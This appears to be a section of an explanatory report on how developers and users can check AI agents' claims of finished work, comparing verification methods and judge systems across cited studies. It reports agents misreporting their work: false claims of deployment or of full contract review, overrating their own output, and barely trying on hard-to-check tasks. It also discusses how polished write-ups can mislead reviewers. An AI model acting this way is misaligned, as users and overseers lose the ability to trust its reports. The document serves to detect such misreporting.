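Checks that developers and users can apply in practice have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the final state | Records that never reached a database | Skipped reading, or a false account of how the agent worked |
| Count from the log | Contracts that the agent never opened | Contracts that it opened and read carelessly |
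| Report that links claims to evidence | A claim with nothing behind it | Required work that the report never mentions |
| Fresh reviewer | A mismatch between the claim and the result | A mismatch that a convincing write-up conceals |
| Direct question to the agent | A gap that the agent can identify | A gap that it has lost track of or denies |

Testing the final state works well when the task is to change something, as long as the test covers the right thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had run against the previous version of the program, and the new one hadn't started.

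For the contracts agent, a state test would show only that a report exists, but counting the files in the log would catch the false claim. Smyth and colleagues did this in OverclaimBench. They withheld the rest of the transcript from the model that judged the reports, so the agent's reasoning and progress messages couldn't influence it.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested how much the different kinds of evidence help. They gave five automatic judges, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent's final answers from 100 personal-assistant jobs. People had already marked 2,586 separate requirements as met or unmet. The F1 scores measure how well each judge found the unmet ones. The researchers also planted faults in other runs and compared each with a clean copy:

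| Judge | Also sees | F1 | Planted faults caught | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing else | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Archipelago | Final state | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
| Sauron | Final state and log | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |

Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both sources but had the lowest F1 score, so access to evidence isn't enough. Sauron, the researchers' own system, uses one model to look for evidence and propose claims about it, each with an exact location. A separate step checks each claim against that location, and a verdict stands only if the verified claims support it. In one job, an agent saved a spending report with an Amazon total of $1,147. The account data in the log gave $1,832.48, so finding the error required comparing the report with the log.

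The planted faults show why a judge needs both the log and the state before and after the agent acts. Giving Autorubric the full log raised the share of faults it caught to 84% and lowered its false alarm rate to 13%. But when an agent's action had silently failed to change anything, Autorubric flagged the clean copies more often than the faulty ones. Archipelago, which compares the two states, perfectly separated faulty copies from clean ones in those cases but did poorly on most others.

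If Sauron kept its 97% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate in customer service, about 76% of its alarms would be right. It may not keep those rates, because one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, produced all the personal-assistant runs, and the researchers designed the planted faults. They also didn't test agents trained to fool Sauron, and text that an agent writes into a file could still mislead the checking models.

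### Linking claims to evidence

People can do a similar check if the report leads them to the evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside a coding agent and copies its messages, commands and results. A model groups these records into steps, then adds links showing, for example, which command produced a file or which test checked a change. A reviewer can follow the links from a claim in the final message back to the original records.

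In one of two case studies, an agent working on NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, added a function that finds the shortest path through a given series of points. After its tests passed, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing points, patched its code, and added another test. The final message reported one passing run. The graph showed which behaviour each test checked, so a reviewer could see how much the claim of success covered.

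Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers catch more false claims this way. They warn that the model's links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. Reviewers also can't use the links to spot a missing task unless they have a list of what the agent had to do. For example, an agent's claim that "I reviewed all forty contracts" could link to twenty real file reads, and a reviewer who clicked on three of them would find nothing wrong.

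The closest measured test is in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), which gave a model written claims about public affairs, climate and science, each with a packet of evidence. The model flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with contradictory, mixed or missing evidence, but also 295 of the 900 with good support. If a fifth of claims were false, as in the sampled coding reports, only about 40% of the flags from a checker with these error rates would be right.

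Shortening the log would make checking less work, but it can remove the evidence. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested how well condensed records worked for finding policy violations in computer-use sessions. Two kinds of condensed record scored 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a model reading the raw log. The missing evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which made up most of the log.

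An agent can also make its report easier to check. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said the plugin should start normally. The plugin then hung when the user tried it. The agent should have named the stand-in and said that it hadn't tested the plugin in the real program.

### A fresh reviewer or a direct question

A separate reviewer can check a claim of completion without judging its own work. Anthropic used one in a system where Claude builds whole applications over several hours. According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work, while a separate evaluator tuned for scepticism gave useful feedback. The evaluator also had the advantage of operating the running application.

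Scepticism alone did little to help Advani's judge models, though they are now old. Giving reviewers a specific task seems to help more, as it did when they looked for bugs before estimating success. FaithDetector, which checks a coding report claim by claim, also caught far more false claims than the same model did when asked a simple question. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that polished write-ups could mislead separate reviewers, who might also share the agent's tendency to play down problems. One precaution is to have the reviewer judge the work before reading the report. Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of Advani's five judges, mostly by a small amount.

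Subagents that share the reading are not independent reviewers, and requiring them in OverclaimBench didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

Asking the agent what it left undone takes almost no effort. A general request isn't reliable, since the prompts in OverclaimBench already asked agents to describe the scope of their review. A specific question such as "Which of the forty contracts did you not open?" is better because somebody can check the answer against the log. Yang and colleagues selected only cases where the agent admitted its error, so those cases can't show how often asking works. A user also has to ask before relying on the report.

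### Work that no program can test

When no program can test the result, a reviewer needs a list of requirements to judge it against. Even then, people and models can disagree about what counts as done. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 requirements on which Sauron and the human labels differed, and found that 62 of the disagreements were about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed. For example, a museum director who asks for a moving plan that "allows for delays" might mean one spare day or a second haulage firm. The director could prevent that dispute by writing the requirement more precisely before the agent starts, but would have to foresee the ambiguity.

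These checks are weakest on tasks where agents may be trying the least. In Greenblatt's experience at Redwood Research, models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work and writing.

Some claims about such work are still easy to check. If an agent writes a literature review and says that it read thirty papers, the log can show whether it opened them. If it says that the review covers the main objections to a theory, someone who knows the field has to read the review to check.
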